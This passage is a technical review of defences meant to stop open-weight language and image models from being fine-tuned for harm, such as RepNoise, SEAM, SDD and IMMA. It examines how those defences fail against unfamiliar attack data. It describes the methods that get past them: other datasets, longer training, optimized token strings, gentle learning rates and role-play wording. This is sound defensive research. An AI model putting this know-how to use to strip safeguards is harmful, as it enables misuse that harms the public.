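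The general failure to carry over to other harmful text is easier to explain. $L_{noise}$ acts only on the representations of the defender's harmful texts, and nothing in the formula requires the representations of other harmful texts to become noise. In their survey of fifteen defences, *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that RepNoise protects the representations that exist when the defender trains the model, but nothing enforces that protection after release.

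An experiment by Rosati and colleagues also casts doubt on how much RepNoise removes. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless text using the model's representations. With the main experiment's settings, RepNoise lowered the classifiers' average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The drop was larger with $\beta$ set to 4. The result suggests that the main defence left a general distinction between harmful and harmless text almost intact, although these classifiers don't measure whether a model can write harmful answers.

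### Defending without knowing the attack

Rosati and colleagues call the cross-dataset failure neither surprising nor a major limitation, since current neural methods are expected to perform poorly outside their training domain. They advise defenders to collect samples from every domain they want to block. But elsewhere in the paper they concede that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attacker's.

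The concession matters more than the comparison with other neural methods because an attacker with a downloaded model can try one dataset after another until something works, whereas an ordinary classifier may encounter unfamiliar data by accident. The defender has to protect against all of those datasets before release. The HEX-PHI result shows that a few hundred samples may close a gap the defender knows about, but Rosati and colleagues do not report whether the repaired model still resisted BeaverTails attacks.

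The attacker's data also doesn't have to match the intended misuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on 300 general harmful instructions with compliant answers. The model then complied with 92% to 98% of requests in three benchmarks of harmful code. Training on either of two sets of harmful code examples was less effective. This model had no RepNoise defence, but the result suggests that a defender who wants to prevent malicious code cannot safely collect only examples of malicious code.

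### Later tests

Later work gives little reason to think that language model defences now work on unrelated datasets. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes RepNoise's protection as limited to familiar types of harm, and many newer experiments use only one dataset.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, is a partial exception. TAR rehearses attacks during training, as SOPHON does. The researchers ran 26 attacks on a model protected against biological weapons misuse and 24 each for chemical weapons and cyberattacks, varying the fine-tuning dataset and settings such as the learning rate. TAR withstood many of the attacks. The weaknesses the researchers emphasize involve the learning rate and methods that train only a few weights. But the attack datasets presumably stayed close to the blocked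 subjects, which makes this an easier test than switching from harmful questions to toxic text.

These results were also fragile. Zloczower and colleagues report that Xiangyu Qi and others overturned the original conclusions about both RepNoise and TAR in 2025 by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data. Zloczower and colleagues also tested six other defences on four models, using separate parts of BeaverTails for defence and attack. Longer training on new samples from the same dataset was enough to defeat these defences. After three epochs, the model was more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, and on one model at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference.

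In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found overlaps between the BeaverTails subsets that earlier researchers used for defence, attack and evaluation, including subsets from the RepNoise work. In earlier tests, the defender may therefore have already seen some of the attacker's samples, although Rosati and colleagues say they kept the two sides' samples separate in their generalization tests.

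Nguyen and colleagues built three separate sets and attacked RepNoise again, along with their own new defence, BECON. The table shows the percentage of answers that a classifier judged harmful, from a single run of each attack.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

RepNoise resisted new samples for a while, so overlapping data does not fully explain its original in-distribution result. BECON was better at first but worse after 20 epochs. Nguyen and colleagues warn that its protection may weaken against harms that differ substantially from the proxy data. They also tested shifted harmful data, but for a company's fine-tuning service, where a user mixes harmful examples with harmless ones. This is a different problem from an attack on downloaded weights.

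A much smaller change to the data can also defeat a defence. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li and colleagues tested a defence called CLAMP on three small language models, using separate parts of one collection of harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of new requests. The researchers then searched for a 20-token string that made the protected model more likely to produce the harmful answers, and added it to every request in the attacker's training data. After fine-tuning on the altered data, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 82% of requests. The best random strings produced rates at least 45 percentage points lower. The attacker needed only the released weights and a way to search for the string, not a new subject or dataset.

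## SEAM: attacks from harm categories left out of training

RepNoise tries to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. A self-degrading model instead lets an attacker train it on harmful data but loses its general ability in the process, so the result is useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, introduces a defence of this kind called SEAM and also tests it with half of the BeaverTails categories missing from the defender's data.

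### Tying harmful learning to general ability

The defender needs two sets of examples: harmful questions with harmful answers, and ordinary instructions with good answers. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's error on the harmful set, and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on the ordinary set. Each gradient points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM's main loss is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

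$$L_{sd} = \frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The defender trains the model to make it as low as possible.

An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ on the harmful data changes the error on the ordinary data by about

$$-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b = -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,L_{sd}.$$

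When $L_{sd}$ is negative, this change is positive, so the step that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

For example, a model with only two weights might have an ordinary gradient $g_b = (1, 0)$ and, before the defence, a harmful gradient $g_a = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the cosine between them is 0.6. A harmful step of size 0.1 then reduces the harmful error by 0.1 and the ordinary error by 0.06. If SEAM turns the harmful gradient to $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine becomes −0.6. A harmful step of the same size still reduces the harmful error by 0.1, but it raises the ordinary error by 0.06.

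SEAM adds two more loss terms. One increases the model's error on the harmful answers, so the attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful questions.

The cosine term is hard to train on because it is itself made of gradients. Its exact gradient involves the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Wang, Zhu and Wang instead move the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measure how much the gradient changes:

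$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

They prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, but rounding errors dominate if $\epsilon$ is too small. Even with this shortcut, the cosine term about triples the training time.

The term does seem to cause the collapse. When the researchers left it out, attacks had little effect on the model's general ability. When they kept it but gave it a hundredth of its usual weight, a strong attack left the model with a harmfulness score of 67.5% and nearly all of its general ability. With the usual weight, the same attack produced a harmfulness score of 0.2% and reduced general ability to the level of guessing.

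### What new harmful data must share with the proxy

The defender can train the model so that gradients from harmful data oppose those from ordinary data, but only using the harmful samples it has. SEAM works on other harmful data if their gradients also oppose the ordinary ones. The main reason to expect this is that their gradients resemble those of the defender's harmful samples.

SEAM may protect against a new kind of harm only if its gradient closely resembles the proxy gradient. In the two-weight example, suppose the new harm has the gradient $(0, 1)$. Its cosine similarity to the proxy gradient is 0.8, but it is at right angles to the ordinary gradient, so a small step by the attacker does no damage to the model's general ability. If the gradient is $(0.28, 0.96)$, that similarity is still 0.6, and the attacker's step slightly improves the model's general ability.

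More generally, if the proxy and ordinary gradients are $\varphi$ degrees apart, a new gradient is certain to oppose the ordinary one only if it lies within $\varphi - 90$ degrees of the proxy gradient. In the example, $\varphi$ is about 127 degrees, so the margin is about 37 degrees. If SEAM made the two gradients exactly opposite, the margin would be 90 degrees, and any new gradient with positive similarity to the proxy gradient would oppose the ordinary one.

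This reasoning applies only to one small step from the released weights, because the gradients change as the attacker trains. Zloczower and colleagues make the same objection to SEAM as to RepNoise, that nothing enforces its protection after release.

The SEAM paper contains no direct evidence that gradients from unseen categories resemble those from the proxy. It plots gradients from 100 batches of BeaverTails and 100 batches of ordinary instructions, and in the protected model the two groups point in clearly different directions. But the plots do not separate the categories of harm, and they show only two of the gradients' many dimensions. Measuring the cosine for each left-out category would have been simple.

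An experiment with random noise gives some indirect evidence about harm categories left out of training. The researchers added the noise to the attacker's gradients, and after a strong attack the model's general ability ended between 24% and 26% however much noise they used. They conclude that the defence does not rely on precise gradient directions. However, a new category of harm could shift every step in the same direction, while random noise changes direction at each step and largely cancels out.

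*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason for optimism. Removing the weights most involved in one type of harmful answer also substantially reduced other types. In one model, the weights involved in answers about malware overlapped considerably with those for physical harm, while the weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions. If different harms depend on the same weights, their gradients probably have something in common. But two gradients can push the same weights in opposite directions, and these experiments did not involve SEAM.

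### Seven categories against seven

The transfer test used Llama-2-7B. The defender's harmful samples came from the first seven BeaverTails categories, which include animal abuse, and the attacker's came only from the other seven. The researchers' standard attack, which they presumably used here too, trains the model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful samples.

They measured harmfulness with a classifier trained on BeaverTails, as in the RepNoise experiments, but reported it as a percentage. The zero-shot score, which measures general ability, is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks without any training on them. Guessing would give roughly 25%.

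Each cell below gives the harmfulness score followed by the zero-shot score, both as percentages. The last column shows results, averaged over 20 runs, for the standard attack on a SEAM model whose defender had samples from the whole dataset.

| Learning rate of the attack | No defence, attack with the other seven categories | SEAM, attack with the other seven categories | SEAM, standard attack |
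|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 | 3.1 / 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 | 5.5 / 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

Before the attack, the SEAM model had a harmfulness score of 3.8% and a zero-shot score of 50.9%.

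At the four higher learning rates, the defence also worked well against the left-out categories. The undefended model became very harmful and kept its general ability, while the SEAM model gave almost no harmful answers and lost more general ability as the learning rate rose. This is the best evidence that the left-out categories' gradients at least partly oppose the ordinary ones. The opposition may be weaker than for familiar categories, since at $1\times10^{-4}$ the zero-shot score was 33.7% for the left-out categories, compared with 25.8% for familiar ones.

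The scores of 0.0% are probably due to the model losing its fluency, which may also explain some of RepNoise's scores. The paper's sample answers from a standard attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ are strings of words such as "to", "the" and "you", which are useless to an attacker.

At the lowest rate, by contrast, the attack raised the harmfulness score by 7.9 points, about a third of the rise in the undefended model, while general ability fell by only 1.2 points. The standard attack at this rate produced an average score of 2.6% with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the higher score for unseen categories is unlikely to be due to variation between runs.

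### Does 11.7% count as a failure?

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang, Zhu and Wang consider a model compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its zero-shot score exceeds 30%. After the gentlest attack with unseen categories, the model meets both conditions, at 11.7% and 49.7%. The researchers nevertheless conclude from the test, without applying their criterion to it, that SEAM "remains effective against attacks in previously unseen domains".

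The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a model that scores 11.7% is still much less harmful than the undefended one. An attacker would probably want a more harmful model. The researchers show that a collapsed model is very hard to repair, since further training on 10,000 samples for 50 epochs raised its zero-shot score only from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. But an attacker who has downloaded the model still has the original copy, so after a collapse they lose only one short training run and can start again with gentler settings.

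The transfer test therefore provides the least evidence about the settings that matter most. It includes no learning rate below $2\times10^{-5}$ or between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, a range where harmfulness might peak before the collapse begins. In separate tests of slower, longer attacks, which apparently used familiar categories, two runs ended just under the threshold, with harmfulness scores of 9.7% and 9.9% and zero-shot scores of about 40%. Longer training then destroyed the model. The paper does not report a slow attack with unseen categories, although these had already produced the higher score at the transfer test's lowest learning rate.

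By the same criterion, SEAM also failed on harm categories included in training when the researchers tested newer models. One attack left a Llama 3 model with three billion weights at 17.5% harmfulness and a zero-shot score of 40.4%, and another left the eight-billion version at 12.6% and 35.5%. Both attacks left the attacker with a model that had lost a good deal of its general ability.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of standardized attacks on language models, uses a stricter standard. It counts only attacks that lower the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10% of its original value. Applied to SEAM's zero-shot scores, that rule would exclude both Llama 3 runs, which lost 21% and 36%, but keep the unseen-category run, which lost about 2%.

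### How different were the categories?

Leaving half the categories out of training is a harder test than leaving out random samples, but all the samples still came from BeaverTails and share its style of question and answer. RepNoise passed a similar test and then mostly failed on a different dataset. Wang, Zhu and Wang did not try attacks from another dataset, so their result does not show whether SEAM would do better than RepNoise there.

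The researchers also report only one split, out of 3,432 ways to choose seven categories from fourteen. They didn't swap the two halves, although the RepNoise results suggest swapping them can change the outcome. A BeaverTails answer can belong to several categories at once, and they don't explain how they handled answers with labels from both halves. If some of those answers stayed in the defender's data, the attacker's categories were not entirely new.

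The choice of test questions could shift the result the other way. The harmfulness score uses questions from the BeaverTails test set, but the paper does not specify whether the transfer test used all fourteen categories or only the attacker's seven. If it used equal numbers of questions from the familiar and unseen categories, and the model remained at 3.8% on the familiar ones, an average of 11.7% would mean 19.6% on the unseen ones.

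The ordinary data is a proxy too, since 4,000 instructions stand in for all of the model's useful abilities. The paper has better evidence of generalization here. The researchers replaced their general instructions, from a collection called Alpaca, with mathematics problems. A standard attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ still lowered the zero-shot score on the general benchmarks to 26.3%, about the same as with Alpaca. The defender apparently has some freedom in choosing the ordinary data, but this does not make unfamiliar harmful data easier to cover.

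### Tests by other researchers

Outside tests of SEAM are scarce. It is not among the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues attacked or the seven that Hossain and colleagues rebuilt for their benchmark. One obstacle may be the lack of ready-made protected models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) left out newer defences partly because their developers had not released such models, though it does not name SEAM.

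In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM on a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights. In their general set-up, the defender's harmful samples come from a collection of conversations published by the AI company Anthropic. The attacker fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 1,000 samples, a tenth from BeaverTails and the rest harmless film reviews. The SEAM model then gave harmful answers to 73.4% of test questions, only slightly less often than the undefended model, at 76.6%. They also found that people can get harmful answers from SEAM models without fine-tuning them.

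This test is closer to a change of dataset than the seven-against-seven test, and SEAM does much worse on it, but it does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar data. In the original paper, harmfulness stayed below 10% when a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful, but that experiment used an older model, a much shorter attack and a defender with BeaverTails samples. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Kuo and colleagues also don't report the model's general ability after the fine-tuning attack, which is needed to evaluate a self-degrading model. If that ability had collapsed, some of the answers rated harmful might have been of little use to an attacker.

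## SDD: a defence that needs harmful questions but no harmful answers

RepNoise and SEAM both train on harmful answers, so a defender who wants to block advice on weapons must first obtain some. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Self-Degraded Defense, which needs only the harmful questions. The defender pairs each question with a fluent answer to something else, such as instructions for making coffee, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. An attacker who later wants harmful answers has to train the model to stop giving the unrelated ones. Because those unrelated answers are good, Chen and colleagues expect this training to reduce the model's general ability too.

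### Collecting questions instead of answers

A harmful question usually contains little dangerous information. Anyone can ask how to make a nerve agent, but writing a correct answer takes expertise. A defender who has collected thousands of correct answers has a dataset that attackers would want to steal.

Chen and colleagues took 8,000 questions from BeaverTails, spread evenly over its 14 categories, and left out the harmful answers. They randomly paired the questions with answers from Alpaca and LIMA, two public collections of ordinary instructions with good responses. In one pair, the question is how to cyberbully a child and the answer is about J.K. Rowling.

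Random matching could occasionally produce a useful answer, for example if a question about bombs was paired with a passage on the chemistry of explosives. To prevent this, the researchers compared each question with its answer using SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. If the two were too similar, they drew another answer. They do not report the threshold or how many pairs exceeded it, but two random texts are seldom related, so the check probably replaced few answers.

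The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with 500 steps of 24 pairs each, or about one and a half passes through the data. It doesn't simulate attacks or compare gradients. The resulting model answers harmful questions with irrelevant text rather than the refusal most people would expect. Chen and colleagues also built a version that refuses before giving the unrelated answer, and they report that it resisted attacks about as well.

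The defender still has to guess which topics misusers will ask about. Testing the defence is also a problem, because a normal fine-tuning attack requires harmful answers. For example, someone testing whether SDD blocks advice on nerve agents may need samples of that advice.

### Why the attack should do damage

The argument starts from a formula for the preference between two answers. Let $x$ be a harmful question, $y_h$ the harmful answer on which the attacker trains, and $y_o$ the unrelated answer that the protected model gives. Write $\pi$ for the model before the attack and $\pi'$ for the model after it. The attacker tries to increase

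$$p(y_h \succ y_o \mid x) = \frac{\pi'(y_h\mid x)/\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi'(y_h\mid x)/\pi(y_h\mid x) + \pi'(y_o\mid x)/\pi(y_o\mid x)}.$$

Each ratio is the factor by which the attack changes the probability of an answer. (Chen and colleagues use other symbols and vary the model in the lower half of each ratio, which taken literally would make the harmful answer less likely. Their explanation fits the version above.)

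Suppose the protected model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.01 and the coffee answer 0.5. Before the attack, both ratios are 1, so the preference is 0.5. If the attack raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.04 and halves the coffee answer's to 0.25, the ratios become 4 and 0.5, and the preference rises to 4 / (4 + 0.5), or about 0.89.

An attack that raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.08 and leaves the coffee answer at 0.5 also gives a preference of 8/9, or about 0.89. Lowering the probability of the coffee answer increases the preference but isn't required. In practice, the attacker wants the harmful answer to become the likely one, and probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the coffee answer's probability must eventually fall.

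The next step of the argument is weaker because all of these probabilities concern answers to a harmful question. A model that stops answering questions about bombs with explanations of coffee may still explain coffee when asked about it. SDD's own training changed the answers to harmful questions without lowering the model's scores on general tests, so the model can evidently treat the two kinds of question separately. An attack might also reverse the change without lowering those scores.

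### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about general ability. They simplify the language model to a classifier that relies on some features that always predict the right answer and others that are unreliable. They assume that an attack produces a weighted average of the original model and a nearly ideal harmful model. Under these and two more technical assumptions, they show that parameter settings exist in which the attacked model is less accurate on general tasks than the original.

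The formula is simple if the two models share no features. Let the original have $V$ reliable and $S$ unreliable features, let the harmful model have $V'$ and $S'$, and let $p$ be the chance that an unreliable feature points to a random answer. Accuracy before the attack increases with the quantity on the left, and the quantity on the right sets an upper limit on accuracy afterwards:

$$\frac{(1-p)S+V}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad \frac{(1-p)(S+S')+V+V'}{\sqrt{S+S'}}.$$

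With $p=0.5$, $V=10$, $S=1$, $V'=2$ and $S'=8$, the first quantity is 10.5 and the second is 5.5, so accuracy must fall. This example proves the theorem in the simplified model. The last line of the published proof would not prove the theorem, because that line requires a sum of non-negative numbers to be negative.

Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the attacked model will do worse if the original has more reliable features and fewer unreliable ones than the harmful model. This does not follow from the formula. With $V=10$, $S=4$, $V'=8$ and $S'=5$, both conditions hold, but the quantities are 6 and 7.5, so accuracy can still rise within the limit.

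The theorem is also not specific to SDD. It applies equally to a model with ordinary safety training, so it cannot explain why a model trained on unrelated answers should lose more ability than any other. Nobody has counted these features in a real language model, so experiments are needed to show whether actual attacks cause the loss.

### Harmfulness after the attack

The main experiments used two Llama 2 models with seven billion weights each, one that was only pre-trained and the safety-trained chat version. The researchers attacked them with 10, 50 or 100 harmful samples from the AdvBench collection. Each cell below gives the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating, followed by the average rating on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

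| Model | Before the attack | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no defence | 26.7% / 3.17 | 56.7% / 3.97 | 46.7% / 3.63 | 43.3% / 3.38 |
| Pre-trained, SDD | 15.1% / 2.39 | 15.1% / 2.66 | 21.2% / 2.67 | 18.1% / 2.97 |
| Chat, no defence | 0.3% / 1.06 | 50.0% / 3.58 | 80.3% / 4.52 | 80.0% / 4.54 |
| Chat, SDD | 0% / 2.14 | 0% / 2.14 | 0% / 2.57 | 0% / 1.57 |

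The protected chat model never gave an answer with the worst rating. Before the attack, though, its average rating was higher (worse) than the undefended model's, presumably because the judge rates clear refusals better than irrelevant text. This makes the averages hard to compare. After an attack with 10 samples, a chat model trained with SimPO, an ordinary alignment method, averaged 1.14, compared with 2.14 for SDD. After 100 samples, SimPO averaged 3.02 and SDD 1.57.

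The zeros may also come from very few questions. The protected chat model's four averages equal 15/7, 15/7, 18/7 and 11/7 to two decimal places, which suggests that each is an average over seven answers. A model that gives the worst kind of answer a third of the time would still have about a 6% chance of giving none in seven answers. The undefended chat model's initial rate of 0.3% requires nearly 300 questions or more, so the two rows probably come from tests of different sizes. SDD's rates on the pre-trained model are consistent with a test of 33 questions, with five to seven of the worst answers each time.

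Chen and colleagues also report that SDD held up against larger attacks and on two other small language models.

### Loss of general ability

Training on AdvBench lowered the protected pre-trained model's score from 45.8% to 25.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and the protected chat model's score from 47.0% to 29.3%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, both models fell from above 30% to below 14%. Harmless fine-tuning caused no such loss.

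The comparison doesn't include an undefended model after the same attack. Harmful training can damage an ordinary model too. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned undefended models on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. At a common learning rate, a Qwen model with seven billion weights fell from 89.4% to 33.2% on school mathematics problems and from 57.2% to 49.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At a tenth of that rate, it lost almost nothing. SDD's drop to near guessing on MMLU looks larger than ordinary damage, but the models, data and tests differ, so these figures don't show how much the unrelated answers contributed.

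Hossain and colleagues rebuilt SDD for their benchmark and reproduced the original results only in part. They had to raise the defence's learning rate fortyfold before it had much effect. It then protected a model against an attack with 10 samples, and attacks with 50 and 100 samples lowered the model's general ability, as intended. But the defence did little against attackers who could try many settings within the benchmark's 10% limit on lost ability. On Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with eight billion weights, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended models, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least on these models, an attacker can therefore find settings that teach harmful answers without triggering the intended loss of general ability.

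### Were the attacker's topics new?

SDD's main tests use BeaverTails for the defence and AdvBench for the attack. RepNoise mostly failed when the attack used a different dataset from the defence, so SDD's low harmfulness rates are better evidence than low rates on another split of BeaverTails would have been.

But the change was probably milder than the switch to toxic text in the RepNoise tests, because SDD's attacker still trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The BeaverTails categories also cover many of the topics of such requests, including violence, theft, drugs, weapons, terrorism and self-harm. Chen and colleagues do not report whether any AdvBench requests duplicate or paraphrase the defender's questions. They mention both collections when describing the larger attacks, so some of the attacker's data in those attacks may have come from BeaverTails.

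Unlike the SEAM experiments, Chen and colleagues' experiments never left a topic out of the defender's data. The case for SDD on an unforeseen topic therefore depends on the assumption that the model learned to give unrelated answers to harmful questions in general. If it learned to do so only on the 14 listed topics, an attack on another topic would have no unrelated answer to suppress, and the argument that the attack would degrade the model would not apply.

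### What two related defences require

CTRAP, another self-degrading defence, needs more data than SDD. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, 5,000 examples of safe behaviour and 5,000 general conversations. It drew the attacker's harmful samples from the same distribution as the defender's.

Token Buncher, like SDD, needs no harmful answers. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails and 800 harmless ones. They designed it for attacks that use reinforcement learning. In these attacks, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those with the best scores. The attacker doesn't need harmful answers either, only questions and a program that scores how harmful an answer is. Token Buncher trains the model to answer harmful questions almost the same way each time, so the attacker has little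 to choose between. It also adds noise that should ruin the model's answers if an attack persists. Supervised training on harmful answers can still bring out harmful behaviour, though it makes the model somewhat less capable.

Feng and colleagues tested Token Buncher with attack questions from a different benchmark, Sorry-Bench. When the attack used plainly worded questions, or questions full of slang and misspellings, the model gave harmful answers to less than 2% of requests on each of two tests. When the attack questions were wrapped in role play and invented scenarios, the rate rose to 13.5% on one test and 14.1% on the other. An undefended model attacked with BeaverTails questions reached 45.0% and 78.6%.

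All three sets came from the same benchmark, so the disguised wording probably mattered more than the topics. When the researchers added a tenth of the disguised questions to the defender's data and trained for another 100 steps, the rates fell to 0.5% and zero. They could do this because they already had the attacker's questions.

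## Immunized image models tested on independently collected data

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so a misuser's data can differ from the defender's proxy in the source of the pictures or the wording of the captions. In their November 2026 study, Li and colleagues, who used an optimized string of tokens to defeat CLAMP on language models, also tested each change in attacks on image generators. The defences were meant to stop a generator from learning an artist's style. Both changes weakened the protection for every artist, though by very different amounts.

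### IMMA and three later defences

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) starts with a version of Stable Diffusion from which an existing method has erased a style, such as Van Gogh's. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, can restore the style within a few epochs. IMMA simulates this fine-tuning, much as SOPHON does, and changes the released weights to make it less effective.

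Let $c$ be the caption, let $x_A$ and $x_I$ be two batches of pictures in the blocked style, and let $\phi$ be the weights that the attacker trains. IMMA solves

$$\max_\theta\; L(x_I, c;\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; L(x_A, c;\, \theta, \phi).$$

The inner minimization is the rehearsed attack, which fits $\phi$ to the first batch. The outer maximization then changes the model's own weights $\theta$ to increase the remaining error on the second batch. In practice, the defender takes only one attack step per round and changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the caption influences the picture. For an artist's style, the proxy consists of 20 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from a caption such as "An artwork by Van Gogh" before the style was erased. The pictures vary between rounds, with $c$ held fixed.

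IMMA covers one style at a time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) shows that a model immunized against Van Gogh's style can still relearn Monet's and Picasso's. The paper's extension, MIMA, trains a copy of the model on each style, merges the copies, and changes the released weights to increase the merged model's error on all the styles.

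*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAMP, a defence against long attacks. The defender trains the model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning is smaller than the one before. If every step is at most 0.9 times as long as the last, even an endless attack moves the weights no further than ten times the length of the first step. But the defender can arrange this only for the proxy data, and other data would produce different steps.

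The fourth defence, from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), protects image classifiers against an attacker who trains only a new top layer. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the sharpest to the gentlest curvature of the attacker's error. For simple gradient descent on a well-behaved problem, the squared distance to the best solution after $t$ steps is at most $(1-1/\kappa)^t$ times its initial value. After 50 steps, this limit is about 0.5% of the initial value if $\kappa$ is 10, but 95% if $\kappa$ is 1,000. The defender therefore tries to make $\kappa$ large on the blocked data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a high condition number is necessary for slow training but does not guarantee it.

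### The similarity gap ratio

All these experiments need a measure of how much a defence hinders the attacker. Zheng and Yeh proposed the similarity gap ratio. Someone fine-tunes both the undefended and the immunized model on the blocked style, generates pictures with each, and measures how similar they are to reference pictures in that style. With $U_O$ for the undefended model's similarity and $U_I$ for the immunized model's,

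$$\text{ratio} = 100\times\frac{U_O-U_I}{U_O}.$$

Li and colleagues used DINO, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, to measure how similar the models' imitations of Van Gogh were to reference pictures. The undefended model's imitations had a similarity of 0.488, and the immunized model's had a similarity of 0.352, which is about 27.9% lower. The relative differences on two other similarity measures were 3.6% and 21.4%, so the average across all three was 17.6%.

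A ratio of zero means the defence made no difference, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the style better than the undefended one. A ratio of 100 would require pictures with no similarity to the references, and even a picture in an unrelated style would almost always have some, so a ratio of 17.6 can reflect an obvious difference. In Zheng and Yeh's original experiments, the ratios for the five artists whom Li and colleagues later used average about 18, and all 30 people in a survey judged the undefended model's pictures closer to the style.

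### Other pictures and other captions

In the test with other pictures, the attacker paired the defender's caption with 20 images from Stable Diffusion XL, a different generator. In the test with other captions, the attacker kept the original pictures but replaced the caption with a description that did not name the artist. The description for the illustrator Kilian Eng mentions retro-futuristic science fiction, flat planes of colour and fine linework.

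The table gives the similarity gap ratios. "Matching data" means pictures from the defender's generator with the defender's caption.

| Artist | IMMA, matching data | IMMA, other pictures | IMMA, other captions | CLAMP, matching data | CLAMP, other pictures | CLAMP, other captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.63 | 15.52 | 6.46 | 18.41 | 12.78 | 7.88 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.62 | 17.13 | 8.98 | 40.08 | 32.40 | 36.45 |
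| Kilian Eng | 21.80 | 10.28 | 11.84 | 21.47 | 11.34 | 16.56 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.43 | 11.35 | 9.13 | 30.52 | 19.96 | 24.32 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.57 | 12.15 | 9.26 | 37.18 | 29.88 | 32.91 |

IMMA's average ratio fell from 20.0 to 13.3 with other pictures and to 9.1 with other captions. CLAMP's fell from 29.5 to 21.3 with other pictures and to 23.6 with other captions. Some individual drops, such as IMMA's from 17.63 to 15.52 on Van Gogh, are no larger than the spread between runs. But all twenty comparisons showed a drop, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

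The best result for the defenders was CLAMP on Tyler Edlin, where the ratio stayed above 32 after either change. IMMA's ratio was lower than that for every artist, even with matching data. CLAMP also kept most of its protection for Kelly McKernan. For Kilian Eng, however, both defences lost about half of their protection when tested with other pictures.

Neither set of pictures in the test with other pictures came from the artists themselves, so the results don't show what would happen if a misuser scanned real paintings. Li and colleagues also scored every imitation against pictures from the older generator, even when the attacker had trained on pictures from the newer one. This could lower the ratio without any gain for the attacker. For example, if similarities of 0.60 and 0.45 fell to 0.50 and 0.42, the ratio would drop from 25 to 16 although both sets of imitations had become worse.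 They do not report the underlying similarities for these tests of IMMA and CLAMP.

They do report the similarity scores for MIMA, which they tested with other captions on four groups of two or three artists. The average ratio fell from 20.8 to 8.2. The immunized models' similarity rose by 0.057 to 0.125, while the undefended models' rose by at most 0.032. In this test, at least, the ratio fell mainly because the immunized models produced better imitations.

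A misuser who collects pictures and writes captions independently would change both, but the study doesn't test that combination on its own. Li and colleagues also tried other variations of the attack, which generally weakened the protection too.

### A style or a name

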